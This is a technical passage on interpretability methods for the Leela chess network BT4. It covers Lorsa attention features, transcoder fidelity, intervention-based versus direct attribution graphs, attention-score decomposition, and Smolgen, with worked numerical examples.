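4. At each square, Lorsa keeps the K heads with the largest activations and sets the others to zero.
5. Each surviving head adds zᵢ times its own output direction w_O to the square's attention output.

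Training compares the sum of the Lorsa heads' outputs with the output of the original attention layer. Each head's activation zᵢ has the same role as a transcoder feature's activation, so Lin and colleagues also call Lorsa heads features.

The terms of the sum in step 3 make up the z-pattern. Each term Aᵢⱼ vⱼ is the part of the activation at square i that came from square j. In an invented example, a head responds to squares a bishop attacks, on a board reduced to three squares. The bishop is on d3 and the receiving square is h7.

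| Source square | Score before softmax | Weight A | Value v | Contribution A × v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d3 | 1.95 | 0.70 | 4.0 | 2.80 |
| g7 | 0.69 | 0.20 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| h7 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 2.65 |

The head's activation at h7 is 2.65, and nearly all of it comes from d3. If 2.65 is among the K largest activations at h7, the head writes 2.65 times its output direction there. d3 has both a high weight and a high value, and the z-pattern does not separate their effects. Deleting a square's term also does not give the effect of lowering its weight, because the softmax would redistribute the lost weight to the other squares.

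One real feature in layer 5 of BT4 is active on squares the player's knight can reach, with a z-pattern that points back to the knight. Every sampled activation fitted this description, although the feature was active on only 61.3% of the squares it should cover. Information can flow between any two squares of a chessboard in either direction, whereas a language model's z-pattern can point only to earlier tokens.

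Lorsa heads are less independent than they appear in the formula. He et al. could reduce each head's value to one number, but accuracy fell when the query and key had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. To keep the model practical, they let groups of Lorsa heads share one attention pattern, with 64 heads to a group in the small language model Pythia-160M. Heads in a group can still have different effects because their values and output directions differ. But two Lorsa nodes with the same pattern are not separate evidence about why the network attends to a particular square.

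Lorsa learns its shared attention patterns from scratch, which works slightly better than copying the original ones. It failed to explain 11.3% of the variance in the attention output, compared with 12.4% when He and colleagues fixed the shared patterns to the originals. This small gain is consistent with the idea that the original heads mix several functions. He and colleagues also found that about half of the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M corresponded mainly to a single original head, a quarter combined two, and the rest combined three or more, which fits the same idea.

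Lorsa heads seem about as easy to understand as the features of an autoencoder trained on attention outputs. He and colleagues had GPT-4o write explanations for both, then use those explanations to predict activations or source tokens. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and tied in 15. Its advantage is that it also identifies the source tokens for each activation. One drawback is that most of its heads turned out to be inactive and were therefore wasted.

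### The Leela substitutes and their errors

Lin and colleagues use 30 substitutes, one for each MLP and attention layer in BT4. Each has 16,384 features, 16 times the width of the residual stream, for a total of about 490,000. Up to 30 features per substitute can be active on each square, so a single position can have up to 57,600 active nodes (30 features on 64 squares in 30 substitutes). Nobody could read the graph without discarding nearly all of them.

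The researchers trained on 800 million tokens, or 12.5 million positions, from human games on Lichess. They reproduced the details of BT4's attention in Lorsa, including Smolgen, a component that models how squares relate to one another. They initialized the attention patterns from the original heads' query, key and Smolgen parameters, and the output directions from the space that the original heads write to. In He and colleagues' experiments, training patterns initialized from the original ones left 11.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% for a random start, so the choice of initialization probably matters less than the number of active features.

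Lin and colleagues report two measures of fidelity, where y is a module's true output, ŷ is the substitute's output and ȳ is the average true output:

error ratio = mean of ‖ŷ − y‖ / mean of ‖y‖

explained variance = 1 − mean of ‖ŷ − y‖² / mean of ‖y − ȳ‖²

Every module has an error ratio below 0.3 and an explained variance above 0.6. Explained variance is lowest for attention in the middle layers, which the researchers attribute to information moving in more complex and less linear ways there.

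An error ratio of 0.3 and an explained variance of about 0.6 can describe the same module. Suppose that three quarters of an output's squared size comes from a part that is the same in every position. An error ratio of 0.3 is 0.09 when squared, which is 36% of the quarter that varies, so the explained variance is 0.64. Explained variance is more informative for attribution graphs because the constant part is easy to reproduce and can't help the network tell positions apart. In the worst modules, up to 40% of the variation between squares and positions may be missing.

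More active features would reduce the error but add nodes to the graph. He et al. allowed 64 active heads per token in Pythia-160M, whose residual stream is narrower than BT4's, and 128 in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. The chess substitutes are much sparser, which may account for some of the error.

Errors become harder to judge when substitutes replace many layers at once, because the combined error depends on the directions of the individual errors as well as their sizes. If 30 modules each write a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another, their combined output has a length of about 5.5. With an error of length 0.3 in each module, the combined error is 30% of that output if the errors are also at right angles to one another, but it has a length of 9 if they all point the same way. Real errors are probably not random. He and colleagues found that Lorsa and an autoencoder trained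 on the same attention layer tended to make large errors on the same tokens and in related directions.

Each substitute was trained on the original network's activations, but if every layer were replaced, later substitutes would receive input that earlier ones had already distorted. A small distortion can change which features are in the top 30, and that change distorts the next layer's input further.

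Lin and colleagues report fidelity only for one module at a time. They do not report how often BT4 would still choose the same move with all 30 modules replaced, or how many puzzles it would solve. He and colleagues did build a fully replaced model, but it was a two-layer language model. It yielded a clear graph of one simple copying behaviour but little else, and they attributed this to the original model's limited abilities.

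Lin and colleagues report no test with every module replaced. This matters less because they measure effects by removing features from the original network, so the errors of 30 substitutes don't build up. But their graphs have no node for a signal that no feature carries, however important it is to the move. They also have no equivalent of the error nodes that Ameisen and colleagues use to represent such omissions.

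### Which positions to train on

Researchers usually train the sparse replacements for a language model's layers on a broad sample of text. For a policy, they have to choose which states to sample, and that choice affects which features appear.

Human games contain blunders, undefended pieces and odd pawn structures that two strong programs would rarely produce, so they suit a study of how BT4 responds to people. But BT4 learned from self-play, so human games may under-represent the quieter, more balanced positions where much of its knowledge lies. Self-play games would match its training more closely. The agent's own rollouts (the episodes it produces by acting) are the natural choice for explaining its behaviour in use, although a competent agent rarely visits the states where it would fail. Its successive states are also so similar that a million of them may hold far less information than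 a million unrelated states.

Rare situations are a problem in all of these samples. A tactical pattern that occurs once in 100,000 positions appears about 125 times in 12.5 million, and a feature devoted to it would hardly reduce the average error. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Two types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Researchers can add extra examples, but only of failures that someone has already noticed. The extra examples also make these failures look more common than they are, so statistics on how often a feature is active need a separate, unaltered sample.

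Some evidence suggests that specialised data helps. In experiments on GPT-2 small that Shi and colleagues review, autoencoders trained on one grammatical task did better on every causal test for that task than autoencoders trained on general text. The researchers had also tuned the specialised ones more carefully, so the data may not fully explain the difference. Apparently nobody has published a comparison of substitutes for BT4 trained on human games, self-play and failures, though one would be valuable.

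Chess openings can also make features look more informative than they are. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on models that predict chess moves from game transcripts. At layer 1, the features seemed to recover much of the board, with a score of 0.52. The score dropped to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess without tracking the game. BT4 receives the board directly, so it doesn't need to track the game, but familiar openings could still inflate an average fidelity score.

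### Small signals that decide actions

Reconstruction error gives most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what the policy uses. Suppose an MLP's output has a component for pawn structure with a variance of 99 and a component for an available mate with a variance of 1. A transcoder that omits the mate component still explains 99% of the variance. If the policy head gives that component a large weight, the graph will miss the reason for the move.

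The opposite mistake is to use features to represent variation that hardly affects the output. In a language-model experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary autoencoder had a cluster of 593 features around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. The researchers then trained another autoencoder to preserve the model's output and later activations, and it had two features in the same cluster.

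*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the agent's actions in the loss. The agent plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which it sorts objects into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. Each episode uses one of two rules. For example, a triangle belongs in bucket 3 under one rule and in bucket 2 under the other. The agent is a six-layer transformer trained first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. It tends to try the bucket one rule requires and switch if the game rejects the move.

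Tan and colleagues froze the agent, recorded its activations as it played, and trained an autoencoder with three terms in its loss:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + β · (sum of z) + 0.1 · ‖G z − ℓ‖²

Here ℓ is the agent's vector of action logits, and G is a linear map, trained alongside the autoencoder, that predicts those logits from the features. The last term penalises the autoencoder for losing information about the action, even if that information accounts for little of the variance in x.

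For each shape and bucket, the researchers selected the features that matched the agent's choice at least 80% of the time when active. At least one selected feature was active every time the agent chose a given bucket, and 78.5% of the time when it chose a given shape. The groups were less precise than the individual features. When any feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because the features' correct activations often overlapped, while their incorrect activations tended to occur at different times. Some single features had a clear role, such as one that was active at the start of episodes when the agent sent circles to bucket 1. That choice is correct under only one of the rules and succeeded about half the time.

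Tan and colleagues report no autoencoder trained without the action term, so it is unclear how much the term helped. The loss also encouraged the near-perfect result for buckets, since the chosen bucket is part of the action. The success with shapes is a little more surprising, but the agent picks a shape whenever it picks an object. Because the method reproduces activations instead of a layer's computation, it could supply nodes for a graph but could not provide a linear route through the agent's MLPs.

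BT4's transcoders could be trained with a similar term, such as a penalty on changes in the move probabilities when one transcoder replaces its MLP. The value estimate would need its own term, since features chosen to preserve moves might discard information about who is winning. Training for the output alone has risks. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders trained this way learned different features between runs and could preserve the output through different computations from the original network's. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replaced model's performance directly and got unstable, noisy results, so they kept reconstruction error as a proxy.

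### Neurons in disguise

A transcoder can also match an MLP's output with features that have no counterpart inside the MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* checks for this in 13 public transcoders for language models. It defines a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest. They were active much more often than other features and accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all activations. They were rare in early layers.

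The case against the remaining features rests on three measurements, mostly from one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

- **Response to small changes.** The researchers compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to slight changes in their input, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and the other features alone scored about 0.05.
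- **Stability.** Two transcoders that differed only in their random starting point shared few features. With about 32,000 features each, they had 9,800 in common, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With a million each, they had only 22,000 in common, and just under half of those were neuron features.
- **Movement during training.** In Top-K transcoders, neuron features ended up far from their random starting directions, but other features kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to theirs. This did not hold for JumpReLU transcoders, in which most active features of both kinds moved a long way.

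The low score for small changes is the most worrying result for attribution graphs, because their edges are supposed to show how one quantity responds to another. It suggests that a transcoder can predict an MLP's output fairly well and still respond wrongly when one part of the input changes. A graph built from such a transcoder could have misleading edges even if its activations are accurate.

Using the neurons themselves as nodes would avoid the problem of unstable features, because neurons need no training and no choice of training positions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* keeps only the most active neurons at each token, around 50 or 64, and treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. With a learned linear correction to their output, these neurons preserved the language model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed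 the MLP's output much less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little influence on behaviour.

Neurons also have weaknesses. Their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker ones mixed unrelated concepts. They were also poor at isolating narrow concepts. When the researchers looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. A chess policy may have many equally narrow concepts, such as a particular defender pinned to a particular king.

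Nobody has yet repeated these measurements on BT4. There is reason to expect problems, because Lin and colleagues used Top-K transcoders, the type whose other features stayed closest to their random starting directions. The chess players rated transcoder features higher than neurons, but Lin and colleagues don't mention keeping only each square's most active neurons or separating positive from negative activations, which might have raised the neurons' score. Whatever the measurements show for BT4's MLPs, its attention layers would still need Lorsa or something like it, because they have no neurons to use instead.

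Researchers could train a second set of transcoders on BT4 from a different random start to see which features reappear, and compare the features' directions with those of the MLPs' neurons to see how many resemble a neuron. They could also initialize a transcoder's encoder with the neurons' directions. In Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same error sooner and with fewer dead features.

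## Computing the connections, including those through attention

After finding the active features, the researcher measures how they affect one another. An edge in the language-model graphs represents a direct effect, while an edge in the Leela graphs represents a total effect, which also includes influence that passes through other features.

### Direct effects in a local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues start by building a local replacement model, a version of the network that is valid for one input only. It differs from the original in three ways:

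1. Transcoders replace the MLPs.
2. At each layer and token, a fixed vector supplies whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce on this input. This vector becomes an error node in the graph. It has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for it.
3. Attention patterns keep the weights they had when the original network processed the input. So do the divisors in the normalisation steps, which rescale each vector to a standard size.

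Every activation and logit in this model equals the original's. The error nodes guarantee this even when the transcoders are bad, so the match doesn't show that the transcoders are good. Ameisen and colleagues compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. A version for BT4 would need 1,920 error nodes, one on every square for each of the 30 substitutes.

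With so much held fixed, everything between one feature and the next is multiplication by constants and addition. A feature's pre-activation (its score before a threshold or the Top-K rule decides whether it is active) is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the contribution is:

A(s→t) = a_s × e_t · (J d_s)

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s is the decoder direction it writes, and e_t is the encoder direction the target reads. J is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change at the source's location affects the target's location. It sums the effects along every route through the residual stream and the attention heads, except routes that pass through another MLP. A source in a cross-layer transcoder needs one such term for each layer it writes to. The version in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* has no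 factor for the activation, so it appears to give the effect of one unit of the source's activation.

In an invented network whose vectors have only two entries, a feature on d3 has an activation of 2 and writes the direction (1, 0.5). One attention head carries this to h7. Its value route doubles the second entry, which gives (1, 1), and its attention weight of 0.7 reduces this to (0.7, 0.7). A normalisation step then divides by 1.4, leaving (0.5, 0.5). The target feature on h7 reads the direction (1.2, −0.4), so each unit of the source's activation contributes 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the edge is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If other features contribute 1.1, error nodes 0.3 and the encoder's constant −0.2, the target's pre-activation is 2.0. The graph does not explain the 0.3 that comes from the error nodes.

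The same calculation should work for BT4 with the existing substitutes, although Lin and colleagues used interventions instead. A Lorsa feature is also linear in its input once its attention pattern is frozen, so each earlier feature's contribution is its activation times the attention weight times the dot product of its decoder and the Lorsa feature's value direction.

### Total effects by removal

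Their basic operation is steering. They take a feature with activation a and decoder direction W, and alter the residual stream h at that feature's stage of the network:

h̃ = h + α · a · W

A steering factor α of −1 removes the feature's contribution, −2 replaces it with its opposite, and 1 doubles it. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the activation by their factor instead, so their −1 is equivalent to −2 here. The original network then runs as usual from that point, and its later attention patterns and normalisation divisors can change.

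Lin and colleagues record the change in a move's probability and the change in each later feature as a fraction of its original activation. For example, removing the pawn feature on g2 made Qxh7+ the preferred move and lowered a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%.

Their Algorithm 1 turns these measurements into a graph for one move:

1. Remove each active feature in turn and measure the effect on the move's probability.
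2. Keep the features with the largest effects as nodes.
3. For every pair of kept features at different stages, remove the earlier one and measure the effect on the later one. Attention and the MLP count as separate stages, so BT4 has 30.
4. Draw an edge wherever the effect is not zero, weighted by its size.
5. Delete the weak edges.

The procedure runs once for each candidate move. The first step measures how much each feature matters to the move, but the algorithm does not include the move as a node.

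This method has the advantage of measuring the original network's response without depending on a frozen copy. That response can include compensation, because later parts of the network sometimes take over the function of a removed feature, which researchers call the hydra effect. Lin and colleagues deliberately allow this, so a feature with a good backup looks unimportant even if it produced the entire effect in the undisturbed run.

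### Why one method draws two edges and the other draws three

In an example with three features, A affects C only through B. B has an activation of 2, all from A. C has an activation of 4, with 3 from B and 1 from elsewhere.

| Measurement | A to B | B to C | A to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct contribution | 2 | 3 | none |
| Change after removing the earlier feature | −100% | −75% | −75% |

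The direct method draws two edges. The intervention method draws a third, from A to C, because removing A also removes B and most of C. This edge is correct as a total effect and is a mistake only if read as a separate connection. Adding A's 75% to B's 75% would account for 150% of C, because A's effect through B would be counted twice.

The number of extra edges grows quickly. A chain of ten features has 9 direct edges but 45 total effects, so a Leela graph can look densely connected even if few of the features are directly connected.

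In a direct graph, a path from A through B to C describes a route that the signal took in the local replacement model. In a Leela graph, the same path shows only that A matters to B and B matters to C. A's effect on C might go through B, around B, or both. One more run, with A removed and B held at its original activation, can separate these cases. If C still falls, some of A's influence bypasses B. Lin and colleagues don't describe running this check routinely, so the order of steps along their pathways is better supported than the claim that each step acts through the next.

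Total effects can also hide connections. Suppose A adds 3 to C through B and subtracts 3 from C directly. Removing A leaves C unchanged, so a graph of total effects has no edge from A to C. A graph of direct effects would show all three connections (A to B, B to C, and A to C), and the reader could see that the two paths from A to C cancel.

Multiplying the weights of the direct edges along each path, then adding up the paths, gives an estimate of the total effect. Ameisen and colleagues use a version of this to score how much one feature influences another. Over 20 prompts, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. They also froze the attention patterns during the removals, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the scores miss when those patterns can change.

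### The cost in forward and backward passes

A forward pass runs the network from input to output, while a backward pass starts from one chosen quantity and computes how sensitive that quantity is to everything computed before it.

The direct method needs one forward pass, then one backward pass per target node to get all the edges into that node. The researcher can start at the move's logit, find the features that influence it most, and continue backwards only from those. A graph with 200 explored features takes about 201 backward passes.

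An intervention, by contrast, measures all the effects of a single source, on every later feature and every legal move, in one forward pass. But the researcher doesn't know in advance which sources matter, so the first step of Algorithm 1 has to remove every active feature, one at a time, which takes up to 57,600 forward passes per position for BT4. The same passes could also provide the measurements between features, since Lin and colleagues use a factor of −1 for both.

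Exhaustive removal is practical here because the network and its input are small. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 24 billion for BT4 on 64 squares. All 57,600 passes then take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 14 seconds. Running the sparse substitutes to measure later features would add to this. For a language model with 100 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 100 active features per token, the same calculation gives more than two days for one prompt.

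### How linear is the response to steering?

A factor of −1 is a large change, and the measured effect might depend heavily on it. If a feature's effect at −1 were very different from twice its effect at −0.5, the ranking of features would depend partly on the factor chosen. Lin and colleagues defend their choice by showing that the output changes almost linearly with the factor.

The steering experiment covered 10 active features in each of 100 random positions, with steering factors from −2 to 2. The absolute correlation between the factor and the probability of the network's top move averaged 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Features that raised the probability were about as common as features that lowered it. In the position with the g2 pawn, random active features had an average correlation of 0.9985 with the probability of Qxh7+. Ten features drawn from the 100 most influential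 averaged 0.9567, and their response was closer to linear between −1 and 0.

This is reasonable evidence that −1 isn't an unusual setting, but it is weaker evidence of linearity than it looks. A correlation can be high even when the relationship is curved. If the output grew as exp(α/2), its slope would increase more than sevenfold between −2 and 2, and the correlation would still be about 0.96. The average also hides a minority of features with much lower correlations. A mean of 0.96 and a spread of 0.13 could arise if 91% of features were perfectly linear and the other 9% had a correlation of only 0.54.

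Random active features are also an easy test of linearity, because most of them barely affect the move, and almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. The graph shows the influential features, which were less linear in the one position where Lin and colleagues compared the two groups.

The tests also cover only effects on moves. The Top-K rule adds nonlinearity to effects between features, because a feature that weakens gradually can suddenly drop out of the top 30. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, which made the network treat h7 as defended by a rook, four of the six later features they list fell by exactly 100%, as a cutoff would produce.

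### Linear alone, but not additive together

Even perfect linearity for every single feature wouldn't show that their effects add up. Here are two invented outputs that depend on features x and y, each with an activation of 1:

| Output | Both present | Without x | Without y | Without both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x · y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x + y − 0.9xy | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both outputs are exact straight lines in x when y is fixed, and in y when x is fixed, so Lin and colleagues' test would give a correlation of 1 in every case. But in the first row, the losses from removing each feature separately add up to 2, while removing both lowers the output by only 1. This happens when a move needs both features, as with the starting square and destination in the policy head. In the second row, the separate losses add up to 0.2, while removing both lowers the output by 1.1, because each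 feature can stand in for the other.

Backup of this kind seems to occur in BT4 among the three similar bishop features in layers 1, 7 and 8. When Lin and colleagues blocked these features' input from the bishop's square, the probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. When they steered the features with a factor of −2, it fell to 0.7%. Roughly doubling the strength of the intervention made the drop five times as large, though this isn't a clean test because the interventions also differ in other ways. Lin and colleagues also report that removing any one such feature has only a weak effect.

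An analyst who wants to claim that five features together explain a move needs to measure the effect of removing all five in the same run. Adding up the effects of removing each one separately may give a total that is far too high or too low.

If the response to a single feature is nearly linear, its slope is enough to predict the effect of removing that feature. One ordinary backward pass from the move's probability gives the slopes for all 57,600 features. Researchers could use these estimates to pick a few hundred candidates and run interventions only on those.

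### What happens to inhibiting edges

Lin and colleagues' formula measures how much a later feature changes when an earlier one is removed, so its signs are the reverse of those in a direct graph. The result is negative if the earlier feature supports the later one and positive if it suppresses it. For example, the pawn feature's support for the queen-exchange feature is recorded as −0.37.

How the finished graphs treat these signs is unclear. Algorithm 1 weights its edges by an "influence" that Lin and colleagues never define, and their rule for deleting weak edges keeps effects above a positive threshold. Applied literally to the signed formula, this rule would delete every supporting edge and keep only suppressing ones. That reading fits poorly with their other results. In positions where BT4 strongly prefers one move, they report an average effect of 67.1% between features in the same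 pathway, which under the signed formula would mean that removing a feature makes the others about two thirds stronger on average. A feature can weaken by at most 100% but can strengthen by any amount, so a few enormous increases could produce this average, but it's much more likely that the researchers either dropped the minus signs or reversed them.

If the signs were dropped, inhibiting edges remain but look the same as supporting ones. If the signs were reversed, the threshold removes every inhibiting edge. The released code should show which happened. Until someone checks it, the lack of visible inhibition in a Leela pathway is not evidence that none took place. This matters in positions like the g2 example, where the pawn feature inhibited the best move.

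The graph can't show inhibition that keeps a later feature at zero, whatever the sign convention, because the formula divides by that feature's original activation. When Lin and colleagues removed the pawn feature on g2, a feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen disappeared from g2 and became active on g7. The graph can include an edge for the loss on g2, but not for the gain on g7, where the feature was originally inactive.

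Ameisen and colleagues' graphs also leave out inactive features by default. When they studied why a language model declines to answer questions about unknown people, they compared prompts naming a real person with prompts naming an invented one, and considered every feature active in either. A chess researcher could do the same with two boards that differ by one pawn.

### Why a head attended to one square and not another

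Because the attention patterns are frozen, a direct graph doesn't show why a head copied from one place rather than another, which is sometimes the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", which the model correctly continues with "Sally". The attribution graph shows the obvious part, that the word came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found it.

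Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by explaining the attention scores, the dot products of queries and keys that softmax turns into a pattern. Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, which a sparse autoencoder can break into features. Expanding the product, as with a move's logit in the policy head, gives:

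score = Σ_m Σ_n z_m z_n w_mn + terms for constants and errors

Here m indexes the features on the receiving token, n indexes those on the source token, the z's are their activations, and w_mn measures how well the head matches that pair. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion and separates the pair weights from the activations. The pair weights depend only on the network's parameters, so they are the same for every input, apart from an approximation for normalisation. The activations determine how much each pair counts on a given input.

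The invented head from the discussion of Lorsa can serve as an example. It gave d3 a score of 1.95 when h7 was the receiving square. Suppose each square has two active features:

| Feature on h7 | Feature on d3 | Activations | Pair weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next to enemy king | Bishop | 2 × 3 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Enemy pawn | Bishop | 1 × 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Next to enemy king | Own piece | 2 × 1 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
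| Enemy pawn | Own piece | 1 × 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 1.05 |

The largest term suggests that the head attends from squares near the enemy king to bishops. The features account for 1.05 of the 1.95, and the remaining 0.90 comes from other sources.

A complete table would have nearly 1.8 billion terms for one position if each pair of squares had 900 terms, as in the policy head, because BT4 has 4,096 ordered pairs and 480 heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers a coarser method that splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable subspaces and reports how much of each score they leave unexplained.

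Another limit, which Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method explains attention scores but not the competition between them that determines the attention pattern. In the Lorsa example, d3 had 70% of the attention and g7 had 20%. If a new feature raised g7's score by 1, d3's share would drop to 52%, although its own score had not changed. The relevant scores are all available, but the researcher has to find the important competitors by hand.

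### Which heads carry an edge

To use this method, the researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. An edge between features several layers apart can pass through long sequences of heads. In BT4, a signal can cross each layer through any of 32 heads or through the residual stream alone, so there are about 43 billion (33^7) possible paths over seven layers.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this explosion by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. Each head's contribution to an edge is then a single product of the two features' activations, the strength of their connection through the head's value route, and the attention weight. The features come from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which accumulated less reconstruction error than the alternatives they tried. However, this approach loses the linear route through the MLPs that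 transcoders provide. BT4's Lorsa features already sit at every attention layer, so edges could end there without losing this linear route.

In one case, the answer depended on which attention heads carried the information. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in separate prompts, whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. The features that supplied information from the word "banana" were much the same in both prompts, but different heads carried it. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another attends when it doesn't. The researchers then changed only the queries these heads received, weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, and the answer to the yellow question flipped from yes to no. A graph with frozen attention patterns would have shown information flowing from "banana" in both cases, but it would not have shown the comparison that decided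 the answer.

A chess network could easily compute things the same way. For example, a head might attend from h7 to d3 only if a bishop on d3 attacks h7, so its attention pattern would encode whether that attack exists. Lin and colleagues' interventions capture the effects of such computations because they let attention patterns change, but they mix these with the feature's other effects. Repeating each feature removal with the patterns frozen would separate the two, because any difference between the runs would come from changes in where heads attend.

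Kamath and colleagues found that attention heads also compensate for one another. To change the output in the Aunt Sally example, they had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest.

### Attention that depends on the whole board

In BT4, the features on two squares can't fully explain the attention between them even in principle. The network contains Smolgen, a module that compresses the whole board into one short vector and expands it into a 64-by-64 table of scores for each head. BT4 adds this table to the ordinary query-key scores before the softmax. Monroe and colleagues use a component of the same kind, the Geometric Attention Bias. The score becomes:

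score(i, j) = query of square i · key of square j + B_ij(whole board)

A module like this makes sense for chess. Whether the bishop on d3 attacks h7 depends on whether e4, f5 and g6 are empty. In an ordinary transformer, a pawn on f5 can affect the attention score between d3 and h7 only if an earlier layer has copied information about the pawn to one of those squares. Smolgen can use that information without the earlier step.

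Attribution by feature pairs misses the pawn, however, because the pawn is on neither square and so has no row in the table. In the example above, B could account for the missing 0.90. If B contributed nothing to the other squares, removing it would cut the weight on d3 from 70% to 49%. The feature pairs alone would explain why the head favours bishops, but not why it favoured this bishop, which has a clear line to h7.

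The simplest option is to show B as a single unexplained node, much like an error node. A researcher could also use gradients to trace B back to features on all 64 squares, but Smolgen is nonlinear, so the result would hold only for small changes. It is probably better to remove the f5 pawn's feature only from Smolgen's input and see which entries in the table change. Nobody appears to have published any of these approaches for a chess network. The copy of Smolgen in the Lorsa layers helps them reproduce BT4's patterns but does not make those patterns easier to explain.

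### Normalisation after every addition

BT4's residual stream is also less convenient than a typical language model's. Many language models normalise only a copy of the stream when a layer reads it, so whatever a feature writes stays in the stream unchanged and is rescaled only once on the direct route to a later feature. BT4 normalises the stream itself after each addition. With two additions in each of 15 layers, the first attention layer's output goes through 30 normalisations before it reaches the policy head. If each divided it by 1.1, only about a seventeenth of it would remain.

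Freezing the divisors keeps the frozen Jacobian linear, so the edge formula still works. But the strength of a connection between two features now depends on about 30 numbers that differ between squares and positions, so edges are harder to compare across boards. To account for this, Lin and colleagues projected the decoder directions of the three bishop features onto the final residual stream before comparing them. Steering with a factor of −1 removes exactly what a feature wrote only if the subtraction comes before the next normalisation, and the published equation doesn't specify the order.

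Removing a large feature slightly strengthens everything else on its square because the normalisation divisor shrinks, and freezing the divisor also ignores this effect. Suppose normalisation scales a vector to length 1, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the first entry is removed and the divisor stays frozen at 5, the result is (0, 0.8). In the real network, the divisor shrinks to 4 and the result is (0, 1), so the second entry grows by a quarter. Lin and colleagues' interventions include this effect, and it may be the only cause of some of the weak edges in their graphs.

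### Training a network to attend to less

All these methods would be easier if fewer heads took part in each connection. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further train a trained language model to use as little attention as possible. For each pair of tokens, a head randomly keeps the connection or blocks it completely, with a probability that depends on the query and key. The training minimises the expected number of open connections and keeps the model's prediction loss near a target by automatically reducing the pressure for sparsity when the loss rises too high.

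A small fraction of the attention connections was enough to keep the loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections with a target loss of 3.50, compared with 3.48 originally. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% with a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 originally.

The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and the sparse GPT-2 and drew ten attribution graphs on simple language tasks. For each edge, they measured how much of the attribution passed through each head and each key-query pair (one head's connection between two particular tokens). Accounting for 90% of the attribution took, on average, 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. In a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the link from "large" to "small", compared with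 more than forty in the original. Analyzing a graph took minutes instead of hours because the researchers could skip closed connections, whose attribution is exactly zero.

Ten graphs from one small model are limited evidence, and some of the difference could come from the transcoders, since each version needed its own. More fundamentally, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model. The original may still use forty heads for the same task, and Draye and colleagues give no reason to think that the five heads were the most important ones in the original.

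Nobody seems to have tried this on a chess network. The scale is encouraging, since the GPT-2 training used sequences of 64 tokens and a chessboard has 64 squares. But Smolgen would still set part of each attention pattern, so sparse attention would reduce the number of connections to explain without making the board-dependent scores any clearer. As with the sparse substitutes, the training would also have to preserve rare tactics and the value estimate, and an average loss over moves could fail to reveal damage to either.

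## Pruning the graph

BT4's substitutes can have 57,600 features active in a single position. For their case study, Lin and colleagues keep the 200 that most influence a given move, or about 0.35% of the total. This reduces the number of possible edges even more, from about 1.6 billion pairs of active features at different stages of the network to at most 19,900.

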